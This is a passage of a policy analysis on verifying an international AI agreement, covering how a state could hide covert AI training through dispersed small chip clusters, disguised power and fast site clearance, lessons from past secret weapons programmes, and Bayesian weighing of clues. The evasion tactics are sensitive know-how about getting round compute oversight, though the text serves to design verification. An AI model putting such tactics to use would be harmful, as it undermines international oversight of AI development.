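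Computers inside a power station could take electricity before it reached the grid. The station would then use fuel to produce power it never sold, and someone with access to its accounts could find the discrepancy. A covert project could also use military power sources. Scher and Thiergart point out that the United States has at least 100 naval reactors with outputs of tens to low hundreds of megawatts, and they think it feasible, though not trivial, for a state to set up hundreds of megawatts in secret.

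An ordinary data centre may provide better cover than any of these. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that more than 80 per cent of data centre power goes to non-AI work. AI chips need more cooling, but they expect a state could hide the difference fairly easily. Some data centres also run classified government networks, so their owners would have a genuine reason to refuse inspectors.

### Many small sites

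Scher and Thiergart estimate that a site with 5,000 H100s needs about 6 MW, as much power as 5,500 American homes. They think a state that already had the chips could probably hide each site of this size. A project with 500,000 H100s would need 100 such sites. About 500 data centres around the world already have more than 10 MW of power, so a state might be able to use some of its own.

Dispersal makes training slower because the sites have to keep combining their results. For a model with a trillion numerical values of two bytes each, a complete set of updates is 2 terabytes, which would take about 11 minutes to send at 25 gigabits per second and more than four hours at 1 gigabit per second. Developers can compress the updates or exchange them less often, but this usually makes training less efficient. In one of Scher and Thiergart's examples, splitting a run among 20 sites costs 30 per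 cent more than doing it in one place, an expense they consider well within a state's budget.

A study that MIRI summarised in April 2026 examined much smaller sites. The registration limit of 16 H100e in MIRI's draft agreement also applied to chips that worked together over a network. But an evader could secretly collect thousands of chips in separate clusters, each small enough to be legal on its own. If inspectors found one cluster, the owner could deny that it was part of anything larger.

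The researcher reviewed published experiments to find out whether such a network could train a frontier model, and built a simulator that extrapolates from them to networks larger than anyone has tried. He concluded that the draft's rules left this kind of training feasible. MIRI therefore added a limit of 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory per unregistered cluster, the amount in 16 H100s. The old limit counted only computing speed, so an evader could have put 50 of the slower A100s in each cluster. Each A100 has 80 gigabytes, so the new limit allows only 16.

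MIRI estimates that this change nearly doubles the evader's cost and requires five times as many clusters. The network would then need tens of thousands of clusters, which is plausible for a large project, since 500,000 H100e in groups of 16 would make 31,250. The cost estimate is less certain because it depends on how well small experiments predict training on a much larger network.

MIRI expects that counting existing chips at the start of the agreement would leave few for an evader to collect. It also relies on reports from the technicians who would have to visit every cluster, and on inspectors tracing one cluster's connections to the others. It concedes that misleading traffic and private networks could make those connections difficult to trace.

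But a state would not have to keep its sites this small. With 100 sites of 5,000 chips, it would need far fewer technicians, though any site that inspectors found would no longer look innocent. MIRI's new limit would do little to stop a state that accepted this risk.

### Inspecting a suspected site

Under MIRI's proposal, the United States and China could demand to inspect a site they suspected or choose sites at random. Random visits are more likely to find a project spread across many sites than one in a single building. If a state hid 100 sites among 10,000 industrial buildings, and inspectors visited 100 buildings a year at random, they would have about a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one within a year. If the state hid everything in one large building, the chance would be 1 per cent, and inspectors would need imagery or a source to locate it.

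Inspectors visiting a suspected large site could quickly rule out a 700 MW data centre by measuring the electricity going in and the heat coming out, without seeing any computers. They would have to check for generators inside the site as well as power lines from outside.

A small site is easier to clear before inspectors arrive. Five thousand H100s fit in 625 servers weighing about 80 tonnes, which the owner could probably remove in a few days. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose members can demand inspections of suspected sites, a state can keep inspectors out of a site for up to 108 hours after they reach the country. A similar delay under an AI agreement would leave little chance of finding the chips, though empty racks and unusually heavy cabling might remain. That delay would be too short to dismantle a 700 MW site.

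Governments also have to be willing to use the right to inspect. In the first 25 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention, no member asked for an inspection of this kind. Military sites would be the most contentious. Scher and Thiergart recommend that states not put AI data centres in sensitive military facilities, where verification would be much harder.

### Chips or buildings

Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for data centres, partly because small sites are hard to find. They add that inspectors who visit a data centre will look for AI chips and ask what they are used for anyway, so it may be simpler to follow the chips from the start. They still recommend monitoring construction.

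Their argument is strong for chips that leave a monitored factory after the agreement begins, but weaker for chips that a state hid earlier or made in its own factories and left out of the records. Chip tracking has already failed in those cases, so investigators have to find where the chips are running.

The argument also depends on how well a project can work when spread across many sites. If it needs one large site, the building may be easier to detect than the missing chips. With 200 million H100e on record and an error of 1 per cent, a material balance would flag a diversion of 500,000 only 8 per cent of the time. A 700 MW construction site would be visible for a year or more, and intelligence agencies might already be watching it for other reasons. If the project were split into 100 sites of 7 MW each, imagery would lose most of this advantage.

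The two methods work better together. If the records show that 500,000 H100s are missing, analysts know to look for about 700 MW of power use, in one place or several. If the parties also keep new chips out of the project, it cannot reduce its power use by switching to more efficient ones, so it would have to keep powering and cooling its old chips or shut some down and lose computing power.

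## How long past secret weapons programmes stayed hidden

No agreement limits AI yet, so there is no record of how long a state could hide an AI project that broke one. The nearest evidence comes from secret nuclear and biological weapons programmes. Only a few are well documented, and they differ a good deal, but they show what exposed each programme, how long that took, and how much the programme had achieved by then.

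### The Manhattan Project

The American project to build an atomic bomb employed about 130,000 people at its peak, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The US Army took charge of it in the summer of 1942, and the public learned of it only when President Truman announced the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945.

The Soviet government had known much longer. OSTI's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project*, an official history from the US Department of Energy, dates the first report to September 1941, almost a year before the Army set up its project. The report probably came from John Cairncross, private secretary to a British official who had access to discussions of a possible bomb. By the summer of 1943 a source known only by the code name QUANTUM was supplying details of one method for enriching uranium. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, later sent bomb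 designs. Most of the spies volunteered out of political conviction. Three of them worked at Los Alamos at the same time without knowing about each other.

American security officers on the Manhattan Project caught some spies but overestimated their success. The Federation of American Scientists' *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* reports that the project's internal history, written in 1944, claimed they had prevented the loss of any substantial amount of information. A state with a covert project may likewise not realise that a rival has found it.

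Germany, the main target of the secrecy, learned almost nothing about the Manhattan Project (Wellerstein, 2013, *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?*). In July 1944 an official asked Werner Heisenberg, a leading physicist in the German nuclear programme, about a rumour that the Americans had threatened to drop a uranium bomb on Dresden. In early 1945 German intelligence radioed a supposed agent in the United States, whose station the FBI controlled, to ask where the Americans made heavy water, a material used in some reactors. The questions did not mention uranium enrichment. Wellerstein concludes that whoever wrote them did not know the Americans had already built huge reactors that needed no heavy water.

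Germany had clues about the American bomb project. The Manhattan Project investigated more than 1,500 leaks, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014). German physicists could also have noticed, as Flyorov did, that American papers on fission had stopped. But they believed they were ahead of everyone else and apparently saw no need to check. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, encouraged this complacency. His biographer Stan Norris, commenting on Wellerstein's essay, describes a false message to Berlin that named people and universities with no part in the project. Groves expected the Germans to find a small academic effort more believable than no effort at all.

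### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspectors, in 1972. About a year later it founded Biopreparat, officially a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. Biopreparat secretly developed weapons from anthrax, plague and other diseases, and came to employ tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. When the United States asked for an explanation the next year, the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, which some American scientists found plausible.

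The argument continued until October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain and described the programme. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992, after the Soviet Union had produced biological weapons for years.

### Iraq before 1991

Iraq began its secret enrichment effort around 1982, after Israel bombed its Osirak reactor. It relied mainly on large electromagnets, a method the United States had used during the Second World War and then abandoned. Foreign governments knew that Iraq was buying suspicious equipment but missed the main effort. Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* notes that part of this work took place in buildings next to those IAEA inspectors were visiting. The inspectors were there to check what Iraq had declared, and they had little practical power to look elsewhere.

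The programme came to light only after Iraq lost the 1991 war. A defector described the equipment, and inspectors with new powers photographed trucks removing it from a site while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. Iraq had enriched only small amounts of uranium. It had also planned to take uranium from a reactor under inspection, but dropped the plan after coalition bombs accidentally destroyed other equipment it needed.

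### Iran and Syria

Iran started enrichment research in 1985 and began building a large plant at Natanz around 2000. An exile group publicised the site in August 2002, although Baker finds it convincing that American intelligence had already told the IAEA about it. Inspectors first saw the plant in February 2003. Iran began a second plant, inside a mountain at Fordow, around 2006. It told the IAEA about this plant in September 2009, reportedly because it had discovered that Western intelligence already knew. American officials then said they had been following the site for several years.

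Syria began building a reactor at Al Kibar around 2001, inside a plain building that concealed its shape. American analysts had noticed the building in satellite images by about 2006 but could not tell what it was. In spring 2007 Israel obtained photographs taken inside, and in September its aircraft destroyed the reactor shortly before it could start. The IAEA heard about the site from Western intelligence agencies only after the bombing, and took until 2011 to conclude that it had "very likely" been a reactor. Syria had said some material it had bought was for shielding hospital radiotherapy rooms, but according to the shipping documents it was for filtering acid.

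### How long each programme lasted

The dates in this table are approximate because governments seldom publish when a secret programme began or when they learned of someone else's.

| Programme | Start | First suspicion | Confirmation | Main evidence | Stage at confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, seen from Moscow | 1942 | September 1941 | by summer 1943 | spies | plants under construction |
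| Manhattan Project, seen from Berlin | 1942 | rumours by 1944 | not before Germany's surrender | none | – |
| Biopreparat | 1973 | 1979–80 | 1989 | defector | weapons in production |
| Iraqi enrichment | 1982 | about 1990, in general terms | mid-1991 | defector, then inspectors | small amounts of enriched uranium |
| Natanz | about 2000 | 2002 or earlier | February 2003 | intelligence and exiles, then inspectors | first centrifuges being installed |
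| Fordow | about 2006 | several years before 2009 | autumn 2009 | intelligence, then inspectors | no centrifuges yet |
| Al Kibar | about 2001 | by about 2006 | spring 2007 | photographs from inside | reactor almost ready |

The five programmes from Biopreparat to Al Kibar went unconfirmed for about 16, 9, 3, 3 and 6 years. The figures for Iran are short because they count from the start of construction. Counted from the start of research in 1985, Iran's enrichment effort went on for about 18 years before inspectors saw Natanz. The figure for an AI project would also depend on the chosen start date, since a state might set chips aside years before it trains anything on them.

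The Manhattan Project stayed secret from some countries for longer than from others. The Soviet Union knew about it before the Army took over, while Germany failed to identify it in nearly three years of war. The number of people involved and the quality of American security were the same in both cases, but only the Soviet Union had sympathisers with access to information about the project. Any estimate of how long a covert AI project would stay hidden therefore has to specify who is looking for it.

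### Iraq in 2003

In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq partly because they believed it had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Inspectors searched the country afterwards and found no stockpiles and no active nuclear weapons programme.

Several clues had misled the analysts. Iraq had secretly destroyed weapons in 1991 without keeping adequate records, so inspectors could not tell destroyed weapons from hidden ones. It had tried to buy aluminium tubes that the CIA thought were for centrifuges, while specialists at the US Department of Energy correctly judged them more suitable for rockets. Documents about a uranium purchase from Niger turned out to be forgeries. An Iraqi refugee in Germany, code-named Curveball, described mobile laboratories for biological weapons and later admitted that he had made them up. Satellite images seemed to show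 increasing activity at suspected chemical sites, but a US presidential commission found that the increase may have appeared only because the satellites were taking more pictures.

Iraq's own conduct made it easier to believe, wrongly, that it still had a secret weapons programme. It had deceived inspectors before 1991 and was still cooperating poorly. According to *Separating isotope facts from fallacies*, a comparison of American, British and West German assessments of nuclear programmes, Iraq's deliberate ambiguity, meant to deter Iran, probably also influenced the Americans. When inspectors returned in late 2002 and found no weapons programme, American intelligence gave their findings too little weight.

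An AI agreement would be open to a similar mistake. A country that had lost the paperwork for 300,000 scrapped chips would have much the same records as a country that had hidden the chips. *Separating isotope facts from fallacies* mainly examines how the three intelligence communities judged India and Argentina during the Cold War. It found that they did not habitually exaggerate the risk of nuclear weapons, except where they expected an arms race. American and Chinese analysts watching each other's AI programmes would probably expect an arms race too.

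### What exposed the programmes

Spies or defectors provided the decisive evidence of the Manhattan Project, Biopreparat and Iraq's enrichment effort. At Al Kibar, the decisive evidence was photographs taken inside the building. The sources that led to Natanz and Fordow are not fully public. Satellite images helped to locate or check several of the sites, but they are not known to have been decisive on their own in any of these cases.

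This probably overstates the importance of human sources somewhat, because governments can talk about a defector who has already left but keep an intercept secret while it is still producing information. Satellite images have also become sharper and far more frequent since the 1980s. Even so, in the fairly recent case of Al Kibar, analysts could see the building but needed evidence from inside to know what it was.

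International inspectors rarely made the first discovery. Baker counts four states in which the IAEA investigated what proved to be undeclared nuclear facilities. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, the agency began investigating mainly or entirely because of tips from national intelligence agencies, and in Iraq it had special powers after the war. Inspectors were more useful for testing suspicions and producing findings that other governments would accept. In North Korea, though, their first inspections of declared sites showed that the country had processed more plutonium than it admitted.

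Proof often came years after the first suspicion. The gap was about ten years for Biopreparat and perhaps one or two for Al Kibar. An international finding can take even longer, as the IAEA's conclusion on Syria did. According to its report for 2021, the IAEA was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 states that had accepted its stronger inspection rules had undeclared nuclear activities.

### Whether discovery came in time

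Natanz, Fordow, Al Kibar and Iraq's enrichment effort were all discovered before they had produced a weapon, but Biopreparat had already produced weapons by the time it was discovered. Baker reports that no state has acquired nuclear weapons while a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. That is encouraging for arms control, but discovery has not always been enough to stop a country getting the bomb. North Korea's false declaration came to light in the early 1990s, and the country later left the treaty and tested a bomb in 2006.

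Israel's reactor at Dimona is a closer example of detection that may have come too late. The United States identified it in 1960, while it was still under construction and years before Israel had a bomb. The Wilson Center's *Desert Mystery* suggests that if the Americans had found it one or two years earlier, pressure on its French and Norwegian suppliers might have ended the project.

Intelligence agencies that know a programme exists may still not know how far it has got. American intelligence correctly concluded during the Second World War that Germany was well behind in building a bomb, but failed to predict the first Soviet test in August 1949, according to a review in War on the Rocks. In 1969 British intelligence promised ministers at least six months' warning of a full-scale Indian nuclear test, but not of a simple demonstration. Ministers got no such warning before India exploded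 a device in May 1974.

Monitoring worked better when Russia violated the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. The United States accused Russia of developing a banned missile about five years after the work began. Testing seems to have continued for another two years, and five years after the accusation Russia had deployed fewer than 100 of the missiles. Baker tentatively judges that American monitoring was adequate. However, a country has to flight-test a missile before it can rely on it, and foreign governments can watch those flights, whereas a developer can test an AI model indoors.

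### Programmes missing from the record

The table shows how long exposed programmes lasted. It cannot include programmes that nobody ever found, so a new programme's likely duration could be different.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. The five programmes from Biopreparat to Al Kibar ran for a total of about 37 years before they were confirmed, and the Manhattan Project adds three years in which Germany failed to find it. That makes five discoveries in about 40 years of hiding, or one every eight years. Counting Iran's effort from 1985 changes the rate to one every 11 years. Also including two programmes that each ran for ten years and ended unnoticed would make it one every 15 years, but nobody knows how many such programmes there were.

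Baker gives two reasons to think that few nuclear programmes have stayed completely secret. A state that wants a bomb for deterrence or prestige has a reason to let others know once it succeeds. New governments also reveal what their predecessors did. South Africa announced in 1993 that it had built six nuclear weapons, but only after dismantling them. The first reason is weaker for AI, because a state could use a powerful model for research, espionage or cyberattacks without revealing it, and might gain more by keeping it secret.

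Programmes that ended early are also missing from the data. Some ended because their governments lost interest, and leaving out the years they stayed hidden makes detection look faster than it was. Others may have ended because a foreign government found out quickly and applied pressure in private, and leaving those out makes detection look slower. There is no good way to tell which effect is larger.

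Even after the discoveries of Natanz, Fordow and Al Kibar, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded in early 2014 that the abilities needed to find undeclared facilities and covert operations were "either inadequate, or more often, do not exist". The Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported this in *Pentagon study finds agencies ill-equipped to detect emerging nuclear nations*.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

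One large advantage of AI chips over uranium for verification is that very few factories can make the most advanced chips, while uranium comes from many countries. Baker expects this to help inspectors. He argues that, with enough preparation, most of the foreseeable problems of verifying an AI treaty would be no worse than those nuclear arms control has overcome. His argument covers training on thousands of specialised chips, not AI that runs on ordinary hardware.

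The National Academies' *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005) considers three routes to a hidden stock: keeping existing stocks undeclared, producing new material at secret plants, and diverting material from declared sites. Baker found no case of a state trying to divert enough material for a bomb from a facility under full IAEA safeguards. States that cheated usually built separate facilities. If AI inspections were equally good, a cheating state would probably use undeclared chips rather than those in its registered data centres.

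Good Authority, a site where political scientists explain their research, reports that intelligence assessments of nuclear programmes were typically less accurate when the programme imported a lot, so imports may be harder to track than one might expect. It also reports that assessments tended to be better when IAEA inspections were stricter, even when inspectors saw only declared sites. That is a reason to inspect registered data centres even if the hidden project is somewhere else.

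AI projects leave no physical traces as hard to erase as those of nuclear work. Enrichment scatters tiny particles of uranium, and in recent years inspectors have found such particles at three undeclared sites in Iran, which struggled to explain them. AI chips draw power and give off heat only while running, so inspectors who arrived after a project ended would depend on archived images, purchase records and people who had worked at the site.

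AI models also differ from nuclear material in that they can be copied. When a state removes plutonium from a store, an inspector can measure the loss, but copying a model leaves the original unchanged. Bombing Al Kibar destroyed the reactor, whereas closing a covert data centre would not destroy copies of a model kept elsewhere. Those copies would still need chips to run, and other parties could look for the chips. Baker also finds no obvious nuclear precedent for inspectors having to establish what a computer was calculating.

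The good record of nuclear verification comes mostly from systems that followed weaker ones. The IAEA got its stronger rules, the Additional Protocol, because it had missed Iraq's programme. Governments agreed the model text in 1997, six years after the discovery, and each state then had to accept it separately. The protocol has had no known major failure, but it has hardly been tested, because Iran is the only state known to have pursued a weapons programme while applying it. An AI agreement might not survive its first serious failure if inspectors needed six years to correct it. Baker recommends starting with a limited verification system for AI whose powers can grow quickly.

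### When concealment improves faster than detection

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, Allison and Herzog (2025) model a race between technologies that help states build nuclear weapons in secret and technologies that help others detect such efforts. They focus on how AI could help build nuclear weapons, but their model can also help in thinking about hidden AI projects.

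They give each side a score. Detection starts at 50 and rises in steps, because governments tend to improve it after a crisis such as the discovery in Iraq. Concealment starts at 20 and grows smoothly towards a ceiling of 120, driven by commercial technology. If *A* is the concealment score minus the detection score, the probability of detecting an attempt is

*P* = 0.10 + 0.90 / (1 + e^(0.4*A*))

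The probability of detection is 91 per cent when the detection score is 5.5 points higher than the concealment score, 55 per cent when the two are equal, and 12 per cent when the concealment score is 10 points higher.

The model assumes that states together make 0.05 secret attempts a year. When AI progress is slow, concealment overtakes detection after about six years, and the expected number of undetected attempts in a decade is 0.17. In the fastest case, concealment overtakes detection after about one year, and the expected number is 0.40. Three large, early improvements in detection reduce the expected number almost to zero in the slow case, but only to 0.39 in the fastest. If states also make more attempts once they see that hiding has become easier, the expected number in the fastest case is 1.44, or 0.90 with the improvements in detection.

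Allison and Herzog say the model is not a forecast, and its inputs are mostly assumptions. They support the rate of attempts partly by counting programmes discovered since 1991, which leaves out any that stayed hidden. They also base the strength of detection on the IAEA's goal of a roughly 90 per cent chance of detecting a large diversion. That is a target for material under inspection, and the historical record gives no reason to expect the same success at secret sites.

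The difference between slow and fast progress is still useful for AI agreements. Commercial developers are already improving algorithms and methods for training across many small sites, and both help a covert project to hide. If these methods improve quickly, adding satellites and inspectors may not be enough for detection to keep up. Allison and Herzog conclude that in their fastest case governments would gain more from controlling the technologies that help proliferators, or from reducing the desire for weapons, than from investing more in detection. Plan A's limits on algorithmic progress are based on similar reasoning.

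## How separate clues become a finding that a project exists

In the nuclear cases, governments usually had clues years before they had proof. A covert AI project would probably leave clues of similarly mixed quality, such as a shortfall in chip records or a remark by an engineer. Inspectors and intelligence agencies would have to judge how strongly the clues together suggest a project and whether to act on them.

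### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification for an AI agreement, three that use hardware and three that rely mainly on people. Each layer could in principle verify compliance on its own.

| Layer | At declared sites | Against undeclared chips |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | chips sign a record of the work they ran | chips that refuse to run forbidden work |
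| Network taps | devices copy a sample of the data passing between chips | tracking chips from the factory, or locked servers |
| Analog sensors | devices measure power use and similar signals | tracking chips from the factory, or locked servers |
| Whistleblower programmes | staff report false declarations | staff report a hidden site |
| Interviews | inspectors look for contradictions | inspectors look for contradictions |
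| National intelligence | spies, intercepts and cyber operations | spies, intercepts and cyber operations |

Network taps and sensors let inspectors compare what chips are doing with what their operator has declared, but they can't reveal a site where nobody has installed them. To deal with hidden chips, inspectors could check random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction, and manufacturers could make tamper-proof chips or servers that block forbidden work. In one version, a chip slows down unless it regularly receives a new licence, so a diverted chip would soon be of little use.

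These methods do little about chips that a state hid before the agreement began. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that someone would first have to find the chip factories and perhaps the older clusters, probably with satellite images and other non-technical methods. Of the six layers, only whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence therefore remain useful against chips diverted before the agreement.

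A cheating state would choose the route inspectors are least likely to detect, so the whole scheme is roughly as strong as its weakest part. If inspectors had a 95 per cent chance of detecting forbidden training at a declared site but only a 30 per cent chance of detecting a hidden site, the state would train at a hidden site.

Several layers of detection covering the same route reinforce each other. Three independent layers, each with a 20 per cent chance per year of exposing a hidden site, would together have a 49 per cent chance (1 − 0.8^3). But a state could weaken whistleblowing, interviews and human spying at once by confining its project to a small, closely watched group. If all three depended on the same few discontented employees, the combined chance would be closer to 20 per cent.

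Baker and colleagues list 15 further methods, including satellite images and financial audits. They treat these as supplements because a state could evade most of them even if inspectors used them well. But evading one method may expose the project to another. An underwater data centre would be hard to find by satellite, but few companies have experience of building one, and their employees could reveal the project.

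### What the Oxford Martin report concludes

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues also base verification mainly on hardware. They choose pessimistic assumptions, including that developers can train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency. Even so, they conclude that a few years of serious work would allow states to verify compliance with rules on computing in data centres, which they cannot do today. One scheme would need simple monitoring hardware in those data centres and a neutral data centre, built and secured by both sides, to check the results.

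A state can prove that it has an AI system by demonstrating it, but proving that it has no hidden sites is harder, because full openness about its known laboratories does not rule out others. Harack and colleagues suggest starting from declared sites and searching separately for any that were left out. The supply of computing power is also finite, so the more of it the parties account for, the smaller any hidden project can be.

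Satellites and spies help search for omissions, but Harack and colleagues do not think they would be enough on their own to verify compliance with rules on AI. A satellite image shows the rough size of a data centre but not what its chips are computing. An intelligence agency may also lose its access when the other state improves its security.

Baker and colleagues count whistleblower programmes and interviews as full layers, though of unclear effectiveness. Harack and colleagues think such methods are severely limited when the stakes are high, because a state can keep inspectors away from anyone who has seen a violation. This disagreement matters most for chips hidden before the deal, because most of the remaining ways to find them rely on people. The history of secret weapons programmes partly supports Baker and colleagues, but the people who exposed those programmes were mainly spies and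 defectors, not employees using an official channel.

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, co-wrote both reports, so their agreement is not entirely independent evidence. Intelligence analysts face the same problem when several reports support each other.

### Combining clues

Analysts can express the strength of a clue as a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the clue is if a covert project exists than if none does. If an anomaly in electricity data would appear in 50 per cent of cases with a project and 10 per cent of cases without one, its likelihood ratio is 5.

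Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives

odds after the clue = odds before the clue × likelihood ratio

If the analysts start with a probability of 10 per cent, the odds of a project are 1 to 9. One clue with a ratio of 5 raises the odds to 5 to 9, a probability of 36 per cent. Three independent clues with the same ratio multiply the initial odds by 125, which gives 125 to 9, or 93 per cent.

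This works only if the clues are independent. If the electricity data, a customs report and a tip from an allied agency all come from one informant, they count as one clue, and the probability is only 36 per cent.

Even a small chance that the clues share a source makes a project much less probable. Suppose each clue again has a 50 per cent chance of appearing with a project and a 10 per cent chance without one. If there is a 10 per cent chance that all three come from one source, the probability of a project drops from 93 to 62 per cent. If that chance is 50 per cent, the probability drops to 41 per cent. This happens because, without a project, three independent clues would appear together in only one case in a thousand, whereas one mistaken informant could produce all three reports in one case in ten.

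Analysts also have to count the clues they looked for and did not find. If they check for three independent clues of this kind and find only one, the probability rises from 10 to about 15 per cent. A briefing that mentioned only the clue they found would overstate the probability as 36 per cent.

The starting probability is itself a judgment. With the same three independent clues, an analyst who began at 2 per cent would end at 72 per cent, and one who began at 30 per cent would end at 98 per cent. Two governments could therefore assess the same evidence competently and still disagree about whether to act.

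### Innocent explanations and false alarms

A state that expects scrutiny can weaken the clues by preparing innocent explanations for them. For example, it could subsidise heavy cooling and new electrical substations at many ordinary factories. If that made a suspicious pattern more common in cases without a project, raising its frequency from 10 to 40 per cent, the likelihood ratio would fall from 5 to 1.25. Three such clues would then raise the probability of a project from 10 per cent to only 18 per cent.

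The state could also set up harmless sites that look suspicious. Inspectors would waste visits on them, and other governments might take the next accusation less seriously.

A state's innocent explanation is more convincing if it agrees with records the state does not control. If a state blames a fire for the loss of 50,000 chips, inspectors can ask to see the remains and check archived satellite images of the building. But analysts who assume that every innocent explanation is a trick leave a compliant state no way to clear itself, which was part of Iraq's problem in 2003.

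False alarms also arise without deception when analysts search many places. Suppose software searching satellite images flags a country's one hidden data centre along with 500 innocent buildings. A second, independent check that clears 99 per cent of innocent buildings would leave about five false leads alongside the real one. A third check that clears 95 per cent of the remaining false leads would leave an average of 0.25, so a building that passed all three tests would have about an 80 per cent chance of being the hidden site.

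That calculation assumes that a hidden site exists. If there is only a 10 per cent chance that one does, a building that passes the same three tests has about a 29 per cent chance of being a covert data centre. That is easily enough to justify a visit, but an accusation would probably be wrong.

Monitoring many kinds of clue also makes false alarms more likely. If an agency follows 200 independent indicators, and each gives a false alarm in 1 per cent of years, the agency has an 87 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in any given year.

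### Suspicion, strong evidence and unambiguous evidence

Suspicion gives a government reason to ask questions, and a 36 per cent probability that a project exists would be more than enough for that. Strong evidence, such as evidence that raises the probability to 93 per cent, makes a project much more likely than not but leaves room for an innocent explanation. Unambiguous evidence, such as inspectors finding an undeclared hall full of running AI chips, leaves no reasonable alternative and would convince other governments.

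These standards require very different amounts of evidence. If the initial probability that a project exists is 10 per cent, clues with a combined likelihood ratio of 9 raise it to 50 per cent. Raising it to 99 per cent takes a combined ratio of 891.

The AI Futures Project's estimate of how much compute China could keep out of the deal assumes only that the United States lacks "unambiguous evidence", so it understates how much the United States might suspect. If the traces of a diversion had a combined ratio of 100, American analysts would still be 92 per cent sure of it, though well short of 99 per cent. To avoid strong suspicion as well, China might have to divert much less. The United States could demand inspections or leave the agreement on strong suspicion alone, so a lack of proof would not make the diversion safe for China.

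An agency may also have conclusive evidence that it cannot show anyone, because revealing the evidence can reveal how the agency got it, and the source may then be lost. Harack and colleagues call this the disclosure dilemma. A government could use the secret evidence to choose where to send inspectors, who might find something it could show publicly.

Baker and colleagues describe a series of responses that do not require proof. The accusing side could first ask for clarification, preferably through a permanent commission of experts from the parties. It could then concentrate interviews, samples and satellites on the suspected place or organisation. If doubts remained, it could ask for more intrusive checks than the agreement normally allows, including direct inspection of a developer's code.

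In an extreme case, one state could demand that the other switch off some or all of its declared AI clusters during the investigation. That would stop a violation at those clusters but leave a hidden site running, so against a covert project it would mainly be a way to apply pressure. Baker and colleagues also mention partial penalties, which could deter a state from committing several ambiguous violations that together amount to a serious one.

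An agreement can also make refusal to cooperate a breach in itself. Inspectors could then prove a breach by showing that guards had turned them away from a building, even if they could not prove that it contained hidden chips.

The amount of evidence needed before responding depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. If a needless inspection does a tenth as much harm as failing to inspect a real site, inspecting is worthwhile when the probability of a project is above about 9 per cent. If a false accusation would do as much harm as missing a project, the probability should be above 50 per cent before an accusation is made.

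Harack and colleagues treat the necessary degree of certainty as a political choice and note that no agreement has ever been perfectly verifiable. Governments spent decades working out verification before they accepted the Chemical Weapons Convention, but they accepted the Biological Weapons Convention without any, partly because the great powers doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them. A government that expects AI to decide the balance of power will probably demand much more certainty than the Biological Weapons Convention offered.

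### What silence proves

If inspectors and intelligence agencies search for years and find nothing, a covert project becomes less likely. How much less depends on how good the search is. With a starting probability *p* and a detection rate *r* per year, the probability of a project after *t* years without a discovery is

*p*(1 − *r*)^*t* / [*p*(1 − *r*)^*t* + 1 − *p*]

If the starting probability that a project exists is 20 per cent and the detection rate is 0.2 a year, an existing project has about a 33 per cent chance of staying hidden for five years (0.8^5). Five years without a detection therefore lower the probability that a project exists from 20 to about 8 per cent. The table gives the results for other detection rates and periods, from the same starting probability.

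| Years without a discovery | Detection rate 0.05 | Detection rate 0.2 | Detection rate 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18% | 14% | 8% |
| 5 | 16% | 8% | 2% |
| 10 | 13% | 3% | 0.2% |

A lack of discoveries would be less reassuring at the rough historical rates for secret weapons programmes, which range from one discovery in eight years to one in 15. At those rates, five years without a discovery would lower a 20 per cent probability that a project exists only to between 11 and 15 per cent.

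Nobody knows the detection rate for a covert AI project, and this uncertainty also makes a lack of detections weaker evidence that no project exists. If the rate is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.35 a year, its average is still 0.2, but the probability that a project exists after five years without a detection is 10 per cent instead of 8. The probability falls less because years without a detection are also evidence that the search is poor.

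A state might also start a project later. Suppose that each year a state without a project has a 2 per cent chance of starting one, and that the detection rate is 0.2 from the beginning. The probability that the state has a project then never falls below about 8 per cent, however long the silence lasts.

Public silence is even weaker evidence that no project exists, because outsiders who hear nothing for five years cannot tell whether the agencies have found nothing or have found something and are still watching it.

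### Whether technology could raise the detection rate

In the Plan A scenario, the United States is very confident by 2040 that no covert project exists. One of its authors told a reader that this confidence came from better technology, such as lie detectors and privacy-preserving AI verification. The author thought somebody would very likely detect a project of the scenario's size even without these tools, but was less sure of that.

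A reliable lie detector could be powerful because inspectors would need to question only a few people. Suppose it caught 99 per cent of lies and wrongly accused 1 per cent of truthful people, and that inspectors initially put the probability of a covert project at 20 per cent. If an official who would certainly know about such a project denied that one existed and passed the test, that probability would fall to about 0.25 per cent. A state could respond by keeping the official ignorant of the project. If there were a 50 per cent chance that it had done so, the same test result would lower the probability only to 11 per cent.

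Testing large numbers of staff would be less informative unless the detector was extremely accurate. If 50 of 10,000 employees knew about a project and the test was right 90 per cent of the time, it would correctly identify 45 of them and wrongly flag 995 others. Baker and colleagues, who oppose developing such a detector, note that none is reliable enough today. Plan A's confidence in 2040 therefore depends partly on a detector that nobody has yet shown to work.

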